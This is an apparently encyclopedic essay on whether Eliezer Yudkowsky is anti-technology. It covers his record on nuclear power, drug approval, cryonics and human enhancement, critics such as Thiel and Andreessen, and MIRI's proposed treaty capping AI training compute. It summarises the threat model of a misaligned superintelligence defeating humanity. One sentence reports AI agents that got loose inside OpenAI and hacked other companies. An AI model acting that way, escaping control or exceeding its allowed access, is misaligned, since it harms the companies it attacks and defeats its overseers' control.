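# Is Eliezer Yudkowsky Anti-Technology? The Luddite Label and His Record

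## Who Yudkowsky is, and the charge that he opposes technology

Eliezer Yudkowsky (born 1979) is an American writer and AI researcher, best known for arguing that superhuman AI would kill everyone. Superhuman AI, also called superintelligence, means AI that is better than the best humans at essentially every mental task. Yudkowsky is self-taught and did not attend high school or college. In 2000 he founded the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and based in Berkeley, California.

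He has written about the risks of AI since the early 2000s, at first hoping to build a safe AI. In 2004 he proposed "coherent extrapolated volition", a scheme for an AI that would pursue what people would want with ideal knowledge and moral reflection. In 2009 he started LessWrong, a website about reasoning that became the main online home of the "rationalist" community. He reached a wider public in 2023 with a Time magazine opinion piece, *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, in which he called for an "indefinite and worldwide" moratorium on the large training runs that produce new AI models.

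The fullest popular statement of his view is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a September 2025 bestseller he wrote with Nate Soares, a colleague at MIRI. Their argument starts from the fact that engineers train a modern AI system rather than write it line by line. Training adjusts billions or trillions of numbers until the system performs well, and nobody can read from those numbers what the system will try to do. Training favors systems that pursue goals competently but gives engineers no reliable way to choose the goals, and Yudkowsky and Soares think a match with human values is vanishingly unlikely. They argue that a machine with other goals and far more skill than humanity would compete with people for the resources they live on, even if it didn't hate them. People would lose, much as they lose to a chess program without being able to say beforehand which moves will beat them.

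The claim is conditional, though both critics and admirers tend to omit the condition. *The Problem* (2025), by Bensinger, tanagrabeast and four colleagues, including Yudkowsky, calls extinction the "expected outcome" if researchers build superintelligence with anything like the field's current understanding or methods. It leaves open what later science might make possible.

His alarm has not eased since. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*, published on the book's first anniversary, Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) reviewed a year in which AI agents learned to automate hours-long programming tasks, got loose inside OpenAI and, by July, hacked other companies. They also gave away 1,000 copies of the e-book "in celebration of still being alive and fighting".

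Eliezer Yudkowsky has been called a Luddite because he wants the world to stop building superhuman AI. He rejects the label. He says that he champions nuclear energy, bolder medical testing and the enhancement of human intelligence, and that superhuman AI is an exception. Whether the label fits depends first on how "Luddite" is defined.

### The Luddites and their name

The first Luddites were English textile workers who broke machines in the 1810s. Power looms, knitting frames and shearing machines were displacing these skilled workers, as Goedecke (2026) recounts in *Software engineers don't get to be Luddites about AI*. Factory owners received letters of demand signed "General Ludd", a leader who probably never existed. Thomas (2026), in *The Ghost of Ned Ludd Would Like a Word*, a mock interview with that leader's ghost, calls the followers an army of the dispossessed.

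The Luddites mainly targeted employers who used machines to make cheaper goods with less skilled and worse paid labor. They did not object to machinery itself, and knitters had worked on frames for generations before anyone smashed one. *Mathematicians and Luddites* (Singh, 2026) describes them as defending "the value of their skill and lifestyle". They lost badly. Parliament made frame-breaking a capital crime in 1812, and soldiers and factory owners shot at the raiders.

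The Luddites came to be remembered for smashing machines rather than for the grievance behind it. In 1959 the novelist and physicist C. P. Snow dismissed literary intellectuals as "natural Luddites", meaning people who had never tried to understand the industrial revolution, let alone accept it. Everyday use has since drifted further from the original meaning, and people now apply the word to a grandfather who cannot manage a video call.

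Some people now proudly call themselves Luddites. These neo-Luddites are mostly concerned with work and who holds power over it, so they are closer to the weavers than to Snow's caricature. Goedecke reports that many software engineers have taken up the Luddite cause as AI learns to do their jobs. He thinks they identify with the wrong group, since programmers are more like the mechanics who built the looms and were themselves displaced by better machines some fifty years later. In his newsletter, *Blood in the Machine*, the journalist Brian Merchant presents the Luddites as a model for resisting the tech industry today.

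Extinction is not the central concern of this tradition, and talk of it can arouse suspicion. When a departing employee of the AI company Anthropic said that most people at the big labs believe their technology could kill everyone, Merchant (2026), in *AI may "kill all humans," industry leaders say*, asked how much of this was "more doom marketing". The worry is that a company advertises the power of its product by calling it dangerous. People who call themselves Luddites may well regard Yudkowsky's central claim as a sales pitch for AI companies.

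### Three different accusations

People who call Yudkowsky a Luddite, or anti-technology, could mean any of the following:

- He dislikes technology as such. This is a claim about his attitude, and what he has said and done about technologies other than AI can confirm or refute it.
- He belongs to the tradition of machine-breaking. This is a claim about kinship, and it depends on whether his reasons and methods resemble those of the textile workers or their present-day heirs.
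- His policy would halt progress, whatever he feels about it. This is a claim about consequences. A lifelong enthusiast for rockets and gene therapy could be guilty of it.

The original Luddites broke machines without disliking machinery in general. Yudkowsky's reasons have little in common with theirs, because they feared machines that worked as the owners intended, while he fears one that would kill everyone, including its owners. His proposed methods are more like theirs. In the Time piece he wrote that states should be willing to destroy a rogue data center by airstrike, which is a form of machine-breaking. But he wants governments to do it under an international agreement, whereas the Luddites did it at night and the government opposed them.

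The claim about consequences is the hardest of these to answer, because evidence of his good will toward other technologies does not touch it.

### Who has made the charge

Few public figures seem to have called Yudkowsky a Luddite by name, though the accusation often comes up in debates about AI. The clearest cases come from the investor Peter Thiel.

The Guardian made a milder version of the charge in a February 2024 feature on "neo-luddites", which opens with Yudkowsky and counts him among the "techno-pessimists". The feature classifies him more than it attacks him, and the two labels mean different things. Yudkowsky is a pessimist about superhuman AI, in that he expects it to turn out badly, but he is not making the neo-Luddites' argument, which is about labor and power.

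Thiel's version is harsher and has a longer history. Thiel co-founded PayPal and the data-analysis company Palantir, and he was once Yudkowsky's patron. According to a book on OpenAI quoted in Gizmodo's *Peter Thiel Thinks the Antichrist Is 'Someone Like' This AI Doomer*, Thiel began funding the Singularity Institute in 2005. A year later, the two men created the Singularity Summit with the inventor Ray Kurzweil. It became a forum for futurists and for transhumanists, who want to use technology to extend human life and ability beyond present limits.

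In a January 2023 talk at the Oxford Union, Thiel said that when he reconnected with these people around 2015, they no longer seemed to be pushing AI as fast as before, and the mood had "shifted from transhumanism to Luddite". To support this, he read from an April 2022 post in which Yudkowsky announced, on MIRI's behalf, a strategy of "Death with Dignity", because humanity was not going to solve the problem of controlling AI and should at least die trying. In Thiel's account, Yudkowsky once supported technology and then abandoned it. That is a different complaint from saying that he never liked technology, and Thiel's own funding of his work is evidence against that second complaint.

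Thiel went further in a private lecture in San Francisco on September 15, 2025. He said the Antichrist of the 21st century is "a Luddite who wants to stop all science. It's someone like Greta or Eliezer." Greta is the Swedish climate activist Greta Thunberg. AFP's *Tech billionaire Thiel says Greta Thunberg servant of 'Antichrist'* (2025) quotes the remarks from recordings that the Washington Post had reviewed.

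Taken literally, "all science" is wrong, because Yudkowsky's demand concerns one line of research. But Thiel has an argument behind the charge. *EA as Antichrist*, a summary of his thinking posted on a forum for effective altruists (people who try to work out how to do the most good), reports that he believes the Antichrist will promise peace and safety and deliver a stagnant global state, and that AI is the only promising technology for escaping stagnation. If AI is the only way out, whoever stops AI stops everything else as well, whether or not he means to. Thiel's charge is therefore about consequences, even though he words it as a charge about what Yudkowsky wants.

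The other half of Thiel's case concerns enforcement. He fears a one-world government that could suppress dissent and freeze innovation, and he thinks climate activism and skepticism about AI are preparing the ground for it (Lichtenberg 2026, *Peter Thiel warns the Antichrist and apocalypse are linked*). Thiel has since published the theory with Sam Wolfe in the religious journal First Things. He sees people like Yudkowsky and Thunberg as unwitting helpers rather than villains, because they help to build the treaties and moratoriums that a future tyrant would need (Lichtenberg 2026, *Peter Thiel just gave the public its closest look yet*).

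Lichtenberg objects that this Antichrist looks exactly like the people who want to regulate Peter Thiel, and that nobody can debate a rule in good faith with someone who considers it the devil's work. Both points are fair, but neither shows that Thiel is wrong. A worldwide ban needs a worldwide enforcer, and one can worry about that power without any theology. Thiel's argument is weaker where it assumes that AI is the only way out of stagnation. Anyone who thinks medicine, energy or biology could still advance a great deal without superhuman AI has no reason to equate stopping superhuman AI with stopping science.

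### The case against caution

Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist and co-founder of the web-browser company Netscape, makes the best argument for the charge, though he does not mention Yudkowsky. His *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (Andreessen, 2023), published in October 2023, sets out the accelerationist position that society should develop technology as fast as it can. Andreessen says that his enemies are bad ideas, not bad people, and he names hardly any opponents. He mentions "Luddites" once, howling alongside "Communists" at centuries of growth. But he also describes a six-decade "mass demoralization campaign" against technology and life, and the first name he gives for it is "existential risk", the usual term for threats to humanity's survival, which covers Yudkowsky's work. His other names for it include "De-growth" and the "Precautionary Principle", the rule that a technology should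 wait until someone has shown it to be safe.

Andreessen argues that growth can come from more people, more natural resources or better technology. He says only technology can keep growth going, because populations are shrinking in rich countries and resources are limited. Technology in turn depends on intelligence and energy, and he believes AI could supply unlimited intelligence. In his view, AI could prevent deaths from disease, car crashes, pandemics and friendly fire in war, so slowing it down would lead to preventable deaths, which he calls "a form of murder".

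That last phrase is inflammatory, but the point is sound. When a drug kills patients, the deaths make headlines, but no one can identify the patients who died because a drug never reached them. People who weigh only the first kind of harm will block too much, and anyone who wants to stop AI should address the people it would have saved.

Around 60 million people die each year. On the assumption most generous to Andreessen, that advanced AI would have saved all of them, a ten-year delay would mean about 600 million deaths, or some 7% of the people now alive. Counting only those now alive, the delay would still be justified if it cut the chance of extinction by more than about seven percentage points. Someone who puts the entire risk at 1% should therefore side with Andreessen, but someone who expects extinction should not. An indefinite halt is harder to justify, because the same assumption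 gives 3 billion deaths after fifty years.

So the disagreement is mostly about how likely disaster is, and the manifesto offers very little argument about this. Andreessen writes that "all the machines work for us" and that humans "will always be the masters of technology". Yudkowsky's argument is that this stops being true once the machines are smarter than their makers. Andreessen does not rebut that argument. He attributes his opponents' fears to resentment and promises to help them out of their "self-imposed labyrinth of pain".

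Andreessen has a good precedent in nuclear power. Fission could have supplied almost unlimited energy without carbon emissions, and in 1973 President Nixon called for a thousand plants by 2000, but the country never built them. Andreessen blames the precautionary principle, which he says its inventors devised to stop civilian nuclear power, and he calls the result perhaps the most catastrophic mistake in Western society in his lifetime. His account of the principle's origin is doubtful, because the usual account traces it to West German environmental policy of the early 1970s, which mainly addressed air pollution. Rising construction costs and slower growth in electricity demand also did much to end American reactor construction. But fear of accidents did help hold back a technology that would have replaced a great deal of coal, whose smoke kills people every year.

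The precedent fits Yudkowsky poorly because he supports nuclear power. If his opposition to superhuman AI came from a general reflex of caution, reactors would be among the first technologies one would expect him to be wary of.

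## What he has said about nuclear power, medicine, cryonics and human enhancement

Yudkowsky has written little about nuclear power, and none of it is wary. In the blog post *Raised in Technophilia* (Yudkowsky, 2008), he described how, at nine, he read *A Step Farther Out* by the science-fiction writer Jerry Pournelle. Pournelle was replying to writers who had warned in the 1960s and 1970s that the Earth was running out of resources and, as Yudkowsky puts it, to "all the people scared of nuclear power and trying to regulate it into oblivion".

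As a boy, Yudkowsky learned a history in which the heroes were the scientists and engineers who had raised everyone's standard of living, and the villains were the people who had fought smallpox vaccination, anesthesia in childbirth and the steam engine. He is also sharply scornful of people who take a middle position, the "pretenders to Deep Wisdom" who say that technology is fine as long as it is properly regulated. He asks whether humanity would have done better with committees to oversee the adoption of fire.

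This is how he saw things as a child, so it is weak evidence of what he believed as an adult. But looking back, he still doesn't think he was "too wrong about what constituted a Bad Guy". He says his mistake was to suppose that avoiding everything the Bad Guys did made him a Good Guy.

His only other clear statement on nuclear power is one entry in a list on the website of his 2025 book. He does not seem to have campaigned for reactors or written about how governments should license them, so his support is consistent but has required no sacrifice from him.

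### Drug approval

He argues the case about medicine more fully. On the day of the 2008 post, his co-blogger, the economist Robin Hanson, had brought up how slowly the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved drugs that other countries already allowed. A reader replied by citing thalidomide, which caused malformations in about 10,000 children worldwide but only 17 in the United States, where few patients received it.

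Yudkowsky replied that the drugs that did not go wrong matter too. He cited an estimate that the FDA's longer process prevents about 5,000 casualties a year by screening out harmful drugs, and causes at least 20,000 to 120,000 a year by delaying good ones. On those figures, the longer process causes between four and 24 times as many casualties as it prevents. The estimate leaves out drugs that companies never developed because approval takes too long and costs too much.

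About three years later, a commenter called wumpus objected that the sum omits the harm a regulator prevents by existing. Wumpus argued that quacks don't bother to submit snake oil they know will fail, and that without a regulator patients would have no good way to tell which drugs work. The sum does omit this harm, and the objection would defeat an argument for abolishing the FDA. But the figures compare a longer process with a shorter one, and a faster regulator that still demanded evidence would probably deter most of the same quacks.

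Yudkowsky returned to the subject in *Inadequate Equilibria* (2017), a book about why institutions fail to fix problems that outsiders can see. One of his main cases is Omegaven, a fish-oil fluid for babies who have to be fed through a vein. The standard American fluid used soybean oil and could damage the liver. Doctors in Europe had a better option, but American hospitals could use it only with special permission.

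The FDA approved Omegaven in July 2018, the year after the book came out, so he was right about the drug. How much blame the regulator deserves is less clear. The journalist Kevin Drum called the usual account highly exaggerated and pointed out that one of the doctors who fought for the drug did not criticize the FDA. In *Contra Drum on the Fish Oil Story* (2021), the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander, a friend of Yudkowsky's, conceded that his version had overstated the delay, which was closer to five or ten years than to twenty. He maintained that the staff had done their jobs well and blamed a system that makes everyone wait years after the evidence is available.

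Yudkowsky mostly wants less regulation, in medicine and in other areas, whereas many opponents of technology want more regulation of nearly everything. In a 2016 interview, *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, the science writer John Horgan asked him what he would do as king of the world. Yudkowsky proposed removing obstacles to building houses, cutting copyright to 28 years and making it as easy to employ someone as it was in 1900. He also said that he was not an absolute libertarian, since some of what he wanted would take new laws.

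### Longer lives and cryonics

In 2007 Yudkowsky set out his transhumanism as a series of cases, each meant to follow from the one before:

1. It is good to pull a six-year-old girl off a railroad track, and good to cure a 45-year-old of a debilitating disease.
2. The general rule behind both judgments is that life and health are good, and death and sickness are bad.
3. The rule contains no age limit. It is therefore also good to save a 95-year-old from dying of old age, and to restore a failing 120-year-old to full vigor if medicine ever allows it. Anyone who disagrees should say at what age life stops being good, and why.
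4. The age of the remedy is irrelevant too. A stretcher, penicillin, gene therapy and technologies nobody has invented yet all count the same if they save the patient.
5. Intelligence works like health. If it is good to stop lead poisoning from lowering a boy's IQ from 120 to 110, it is good to raise his sister's from 110 to 120, given a method without bad side effects.

He summed up the view as "loving life without special exceptions and without upper bound". It is a claim about what would be desirable, and he left it to experiments to determine what is possible.

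The argument is weakest where it moves from one patient to everybody. Someone could agree about the 120-year-old and still worry about a world in which rulers never die, or in which only the rich can buy a higher IQ, and the argument doesn't address those worries. But the argument is hard to reconcile with a dislike of technology, because it doesn't depend on whether a treatment is new.

Yudkowsky reported in *You Only Live Twice* (2008) that he had signed up with the Cryonics Institute, one of the organizations that freeze people after legal death. He paid $120 a year for membership and $180 a year for a life insurance policy that more than covered the procedure. About 1,400 people worldwide had signed up at the time. He urged readers who were putting it off to do it "RIGHT NOW". He was still urging people to sign up in *Normal Cryonics* (2010), where he guessed that at most one in ten people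 who accept the idea ever finish the paperwork.

He argues that cryonics may preserve the information in a person's brain. Overwriting a hard drive with zeros does not securely erase it, he wrote, because a specialist with the right microscope can still work out what was there. Likewise, he argued, filling a body with antifreeze and cooling it slowly is not a secure way to erase a person. If the brain's structure survives, later medicine might read it and repair the damage.

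Several readers were unconvinced. One said that the microscope cannot tell in which order the data were written, so the data on an overwritten drive are lost and the analogy works against him. The same reader worried that the company might fail in a depression, and wanted to see one creature frozen and fully restored before talking about certainty. Another compared a frozen brain to a letter dissolved in acid.

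Critics of cryonics may well be right that it won't work, but that matters less to the charge that Yudkowsky is anti-technology than the fact that he pays for it. He expected that reviving a patient would take advanced nanotechnology, which he had for years thought capable of wiping out humanity. He was still staking his own revival on people one day having it and using it well.

### How he tried to hurry superhuman AI, and why he stopped

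Yudkowsky's early record on AI is more embarrassing for him, and it is the strongest evidence that he did not start out opposed to AI. In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky (1999) planned how to reach the Singularity, by which he meant creating a smarter-than-human intelligence. He set a target date of 2010 but said 2005 would be better, mainly because he wanted to get there before anyone could fight a war with nanotechnology.

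Yudkowsky's plan was to build a "seed AI" that would start out less intelligent than a person but could redesign itself, then use the added intelligence to redesign itself again. Volunteers would write the core software in the open, as they had with the Linux operating system, and companies would build an industry around it. He wanted rich backers in Silicon Valley and "no interference from politicians". He said supporters should be ready to "move against attempts to regulate the development of AI, or evade those regulations". If American law became too inconvenient, the project could move to Australia or, if necessary, China. He noted that much of the plan was obsolete soon after he founded his institute in July 2000, because he had come to think a small private team could build the AI.

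Yudkowsky had a philosophical argument for hurrying to build a superintelligence, which he reconstructed and criticized in *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth* (Yudkowsky, 2008). Suppose life has meaning with probability *p*. If it has none, every outcome is worth zero, so the expected value of any action is *p* times its value in a meaningful world. He concluded that people should act as though life has a meaning and, since philosophers had failed to find out what it is, build a superintelligence to find it for them.

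The arithmetic is fine, but he wrongly assumed, without writing it down, that a mind which worked out what was right would have to do it. A machine might understand human morality perfectly and have no inclination to follow it.

He moved away from this in stages. Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001) described how to design a benevolent AI, and he still intended to build one. At that point he regarded benevolence as a sensible precaution and was not sure that a superintelligence could go wrong.

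The break came in late 2002. According to *My Naturalistic Awakening* (Yudkowsky, 2008), it began when he was trying to write a science-fiction story about a physical effect that forced certain outcomes to happen without any mind behind it. He compared this effect with human intelligence and natural selection, and saw that all three steer the future into a narrow range of possibilities. He called anything that does this an "optimization process". Such a process can aim for any outcome, and making it more powerful does not improve the outcome it aims for. He reconsidered the AI he had designed in 1997 and concluded that it would have wiped out humanity for nothing, turning everything within reach into computers with no programs to run and stored energy with no use.

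He gave up his plan to start coding. "In that moment of realization, my childhood technophilia finally broke," he wrote in *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (Yudkowsky, 2008). In context, he meant that he had stopped believing that the future was indestructible and that well-meaning people who followed the rules of science could not destroy it, though a critic could quote the sentence as a confession. On December 9, 2002, at about the time of the break, he wrote that he would like to see research organizations working on human intelligence enhancement with at least $100 million a year, if someone could resolve "all the legal problems with the FDA". His transhumanist argument, his attack on slow drug approval and his appeal for cryonics all came later.

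Most of this story rests on his own memory, and he admits that he is "not really sure what order they happened in, let alone what year". But the 1999 plan survives, so there is no doubt about his starting position.

The dates also complicate Peter Thiel's story of a transhumanist who turned Luddite. By the time Thiel began funding the institute in 2005, Yudkowsky had already given up the race to build superhuman AI as soon as possible. He still hoped to build it safely, and in the 2016 interview he doubted that any reasonable law could delay AI for long. He demanded a worldwide halt in 2023. Thiel is right that Yudkowsky changed after Thiel got involved, but the change was that he lost hope of making AI safe, and he remained enthusiastic about other technologies.

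Yudkowsky's 2008 posts are in tension with each other. Thirteen days after mocking the idea of committees to oversee fire, he wrote that his younger self should have said, "I will not proceed until I know positively that the ground is safe." That is very close to the precautionary principle, which he rejects for medicine but applies to AI because he thinks a mistake there could kill everyone.

### The technologies he says he champions

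Yudkowsky and Soares answer the question "Are you anti-technology?" on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They reply, "No. Superintelligent AI is a very unusual case." They say they publicly champion nuclear energy, cryonics, human intelligence augmentation and human challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to find out quickly whether a vaccine or drug works.

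They go further than most defenders of technology would. They think an invention that endangers only customers who volunteered and understand the dangers is those customers' own business. They even applaud some technologies that hurt bystanders. They think the world was better off because London burned coal to industrialize, even though this caused a lot of lung cancer.

The page is undated and was written to rebut the accusation, so it is weak evidence on its own. Yudkowsky's earlier statements are better evidence because he made them before he had this reputation to defend, but they support some items on the list more than others. The evidence is strongest for cryonics, since he signed a contract. Support for challenge trials fits his views on drug approval and on volunteers, but an earlier statement from him about them is hard to find.

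### Human intelligence augmentation

Yudkowsky wants to make people smarter both for its own sake and as a way out of the AI ban he proposes. In *Why would making humans smarter help?*, from *If Anyone Builds It*, he and Soares call it "a net-positive technology on its own terms".

Its second use depends on their view of the alignment problem, which is how to build an AI that reliably has the goals its makers intend. They think people can solve it in principle, but that today's researchers are nowhere near doing so and cannot tell a real solution from one that only feels right. They compare the field to alchemy, whose practitioners fooled themselves for centuries. In ordinary science, most people survive such mistakes and can learn from them, but a mistake with superintelligence might leave nobody alive to do so.

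People "one or two steps" beyond Einstein might catch themselves rationalizing, and might expect an idea to work only when it really would. Unlike an AI, they would also start with ordinary human motives. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that a team of enhanced geniuses might try to seize power, and that preventing this would not be easy. The two men would choose visibly altruistic people, raise their intelligence slowly and put them in a well-designed institution.

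The enhanced researchers would not be meant to outrun AI. In *Can we enhance humans so they keep pace with AI?*, from If Anyone Builds It, Yudkowsky and Soares compare trying to keep pace this way to building a cyborg horse in 1908 to race the Model T. They don't think brain-computer interfaces would solve the problem, because a screen already delivers words about as fast as the brain can absorb them, and nobody knows how to write a skill or a belief directly into the brain. They still call such interfaces "a good path to pursue."

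Yudkowsky's practical contribution to human enhancement is modest. *Enhancing Human Minds for the Alignment Problem*, a page from If Anyone Builds It, consists of a contact form and a reading list on methods such as embryo selection and gene editing. He and Soares offer to introduce funders, biologists and policymakers to one another, and they ask for "innovation-positive" regulation. They also suggest that a smarter population would speed up science and medicine, which would weaken the case for rushing to superhuman AI. This argument directly answers Thiel's claim that only AI can end stagnation, but it depends on a technology that does not yet exist.

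Yudkowsky puts the AI ban ahead of human enhancement when the two conflict. In *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* he considered a single exception to the ban, for AI trained only on problems in biology and biotechnology, with no text from the internet and no ability to talk or plan. He was prepared to drop that exception if it made the ban harder to agree on. He and Soares also say that people who would outlaw human enhancement should still join them in shutting down the AI companies, and can argue about the rest later.

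Enhancement could take too long to help. A reader commenting on *New cause area human intelligence amplification*, a post on a forum for effective altruists, noted that an enhanced child born today would need 20 to 25 years to become a working researcher. If superhuman AI arrives within 15 years, that child will be too late to help. Yudkowsky and Soares agree, which is why they want the ban first. Methods that work on adults would be quicker, but their reading list describes the evidence for some of these as speculation. If enhancement has to start with embryos, the ban must last at least a generation, plus however long the new researchers need.

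## Why he makes an exception of superhuman AI, and how much his ban would stop

A generation-long ban on superhuman AI needs a reason that does not apply equally to reactors and new drugs. The reason Yudkowsky and Soares give on the website of If Anyone Builds It is "scope". They say that gambling with your own life is different from gambling with your customers' lives, which is different from gambling with the lives of bystanders or the whole species. They consider the gamble even worse when the field is "woefully immature" and the odds are awful.

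In a human challenge trial, the people who might die are volunteers who know the danger, and the doctors can stop after the first bad reaction. Most of the people who breathed London's coal smoke had never agreed to the risk, yet Yudkowsky still defends it. So he accepts deaths among bystanders who haven't consented, if the benefit is large enough and a society survives to enjoy it.

A reactor accident also harms bystanders. The Chernobyl explosion of 1986 killed about thirty people within months and probably thousands more through cancer, but engineers worked out what had gone wrong and modified the other reactors of the same design. If Yudkowsky is right about superhuman AI, a failure there would leave nobody to investigate or benefit.

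That matters because engineers learn a lot from failure. In his 2023 Time piece, *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, Yudkowsky wrote that getting anything right on the first critical try is an extraordinary thing to ask. The field had taken more than sixty years to reach the AI of 2023, and he thought making superhuman AI safe could easily take half as long. He also wrote that if regulators held AI to the standards of an ordinary road bridge, they would close the whole field tomorrow.

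As a hypothetical example, suppose a civilization takes twenty independent gambles, each with a 5% chance of extinction. Its chance of surviving all of them is 0.95 to the twentieth power, or about 36%. If each gamble instead carried a 5% chance of a reactor accident, twenty gambles would produce one accident on average, and engineers would learn from it to make later reactors safer, which nobody could do after extinction.

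The 36% depends on the gambles being independent. If the whole 5% risk came from doubt about whether superhuman AI is deadly at all, surviving one gamble would show that it isn't, and the chance of surviving all twenty would be 95%.

Critics mostly attack the idea that there is only one try. In *More Was Possible* (2025), a review of the book, Clara Collier argues that this idea depends on AI leaping suddenly from subhuman to superhuman. If progress is gradual, researchers can learn from each system before they build the next. In *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, Kraus (2025) likewise sees no clear reason to expect a clean break between AI weak enough to study and AI strong enough to be fatal.

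Yudkowsky told Collier that his arguments don't depend on a sudden leap in AI capability. He and Soares compare relying on tests of weaker AI to testing a spacecraft only on Earth and expecting it to survive near Mars. Their point is that even if progress is smooth, some system will be the first that could defeat humanity, and nobody can test it in that position beforehand. This seems right, but it doesn't show that the first such system would be fatal. Safety methods that had worked on ten generations of slightly weaker AI would deserve some trust with the eleventh. Gradual progress would therefore lower the risk without removing it, and Kraus himself says that even a small chance of extinction is arguably too high.

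### Nanotechnology came first

Molecular nanotechnology, not superhuman AI, was the first technology that Yudkowsky thought could end humanity. It refers to hypothetical machines that would build things atom by atom and might copy themselves. In *Raised in Technophilia*, Yudkowsky dates the realization to 1997 or 1998, during a debate about whether people could defend themselves against hostile nanomachines. Some of his fellow enthusiasts thought walls of diamond would protect them. He pointed out that diamond does not stop a nuclear weapon and that attackers had held the advantage since 1945. He later noticed the danger of engineered plagues, but he never thought nuclear or robotic weapons were likely to kill everyone.

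So AI is not his only exception. This helps his case in one way, by showing that he did not invent the principle to justify a dislike of AI. Jerry Pournelle, a pro-technology writer he read as a boy, expressed a version of it, often warning that in space, sealing your pressure suit carelessly just once will kill you. One reader replied that a well-designed suit would be very hard to seal carelessly, which is a good answer if the designers already know how suits fail.

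Instead of seeking a ban to address the danger of nanotechnology, he decided to run "full steam ahead on AI", the technology he now wants to stop, so that AI would come first.

Readers of the same post also argued about whether a small disaster would come first. Lara Foster expected a nanotechnology accident to poison a water supply and kill several thousand people, after which governments would regulate heavily. Zubon replied that a machine that copies itself every six minutes becomes a thousand machines in an hour and a billion in three, which leaves little time for regulation. Collier and Kraus are having much the same argument with Yudkowsky about AI.

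### The forecast that failed

Reviewers hold an old prediction about nanotechnology against him. The Guardian's *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review* (2025) says he once claimed that nanotechnology would destroy humanity "no later than 2010". This is slightly wrong, because in the 1999 essay, which Ben Garfinkel quotes at length in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022), 2010 is Yudkowsky's guess for when nanotechnology would arrive. But he also wrote of "the virtual certainty of deliberate misuse" and thought the technology could destroy the planet. *Is rushing friendly AI our best hope of preventing grey goo?*, a forum post about runaway nanomachines, reports another version from the same year, with a catastrophe between 2003 and 2015 and at least a 70% chance of extinction. The correction barely helps him, since the machines never came and he was wrong on every version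 of the dates.

Garfinkel thinks the episode resembles Yudkowsky's present position, since in both cases Yudkowsky was far more confident than others that an emerging technology would soon bring doom. Garfinkel concedes that Yudkowsky was only about twenty at the time and that the post deliberately collects Yudkowsky's bad predictions. He also lists a 2001 forecast that Yudkowsky's team would probably build a smarter-than-human AI around 2008 or 2010.

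Yudkowsky has disowned this period, telling readers of his personal website to treat anything from 2001 or earlier as the work of a different person with the same name. In an invented dialogue he also mocked the forecasts of "a certain teenaged futurist", and he complained about people who get something wrong when young and then assume that nobody else could do better. The forecasts he disowned are still part of his record, though it's reasonable not to judge a man in his forties by what he wrote at twenty. Garfinkel's main complaint is that these misses don't seem to have made Yudkowsky less confident since.

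I count the failed forecast against his near-certainty about AI. He once told a New York Times columnist that the chance of death was 99.5%. The forecast counts for much less against the argument from scope, which works even if the odds are far lower. The Guardian's reviewer makes a similar distinction, noting that a serial doom-monger can still be right, and cites a survey of 2,778 AI researchers whose median estimate of the chance of an outcome as bad as extinction was 5%.

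A broader version of this objection is that opponents of every technology have said that this time is different, and Yudkowsky has now said it about at least two. The opponents of vaccination and steam engines were wrong, which is good evidence against fearing things because they are new. It is weaker evidence against predictions of extinction. Nobody would be left to record a correct one, so the historical record would contain only false alarms even if some of the predictions were well founded. Any doomsday preacher could make the same argument, so it is no reason to believe a particular prediction, and Yudkowsky's case has to rest on what is known about AI. But a general opponent of technology would also say "this time is different" about reactors, new drugs and genetic enhancement, and it counts in Yudkowsky's favor that he refuses to.

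### What he would ban

A critic can accept all of this and still call Yudkowsky a Luddite in effect, because of how much his ban would stop. He and his colleagues have proposed several versions of the ban.

The Time piece is the most sweeping. Under its proposal, governments would shut down all the large clusters of GPUs, the chips that do most AI computing, and track every GPU sold. They would cap the computing power that anyone could use to train an AI, then lower the cap as better algorithms made each chip more useful. Militaries would not be exempt. He considered only one exception, for AI trained on biology alone, and would readily give it up. He also wanted allied nuclear powers to accept some risk of nuclear war to prevent large training runs. He later explained that he meant the risk that another country would retaliate for an airstrike, and that he did not support using nuclear weapons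 first.

The 2025 book proposes that nobody be allowed to own more than eight of the most powerful chips of 2024 without international monitoring. In *But you're advocating control of how many advanced AI computer chips individuals can own*, a page on the book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares admit that "something would be lost". Nine of these chips, Nvidia's H100s, would cost at least $270,000, so the limit would mainly affect companies, universities and a few rich hobbyists. Yudkowsky and Soares would rather set the limit too low and hold up some interesting projects than set it too high, which they think would kill everyone.

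MIRI's technical governance team wrote the most detailed version of the ban. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) drafts a treaty that the United States and China would lead. Yudkowsky is not an author, but the draft is the closest thing to a legal text for what his institute wants. It measures training in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations a training run uses.

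| Activity | Threshold | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Training a new model | Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Ban |
| Further training of an existing model | Above 10²³ FLOP | Ban |
| Any smaller training run | Above 10²² FLOP | Approval and monitoring |
| Owning a cluster of AI chips | More than 16 H100s or the equivalent, about $500,000 in 2025 | Transfer to a monitored facility |

These limits are strict. OpenAI used more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train GPT-4, released in 2023, so the limit of 10²⁴ FLOP for new models is less than a tenth of that. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about four times the limit. The chip limit helps enforce the training limit. Sixteen H100s, the largest legal unmonitored cluster, perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second, so they would have to run at full theoretical speed for two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP.

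The draft would also restrict research, including work on better training methods for general-purpose AI, on training spread across many sites, and on designing more efficient AI chips and manufacturing them. Scher and colleagues call such restrictions "normally a bad idea" and say they are not excited about them. They include them anyway because the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability has been falling by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a job that needs sixteen H100s today would need less than one in three years. Progress can also come in jumps, as when the transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut the requirement about sevenfold. If research continued, inspectors would eventually have to monitor home computers, which Scher and colleagues consider morally undesirable and perhaps impossible.

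### The case that the label fits by effect

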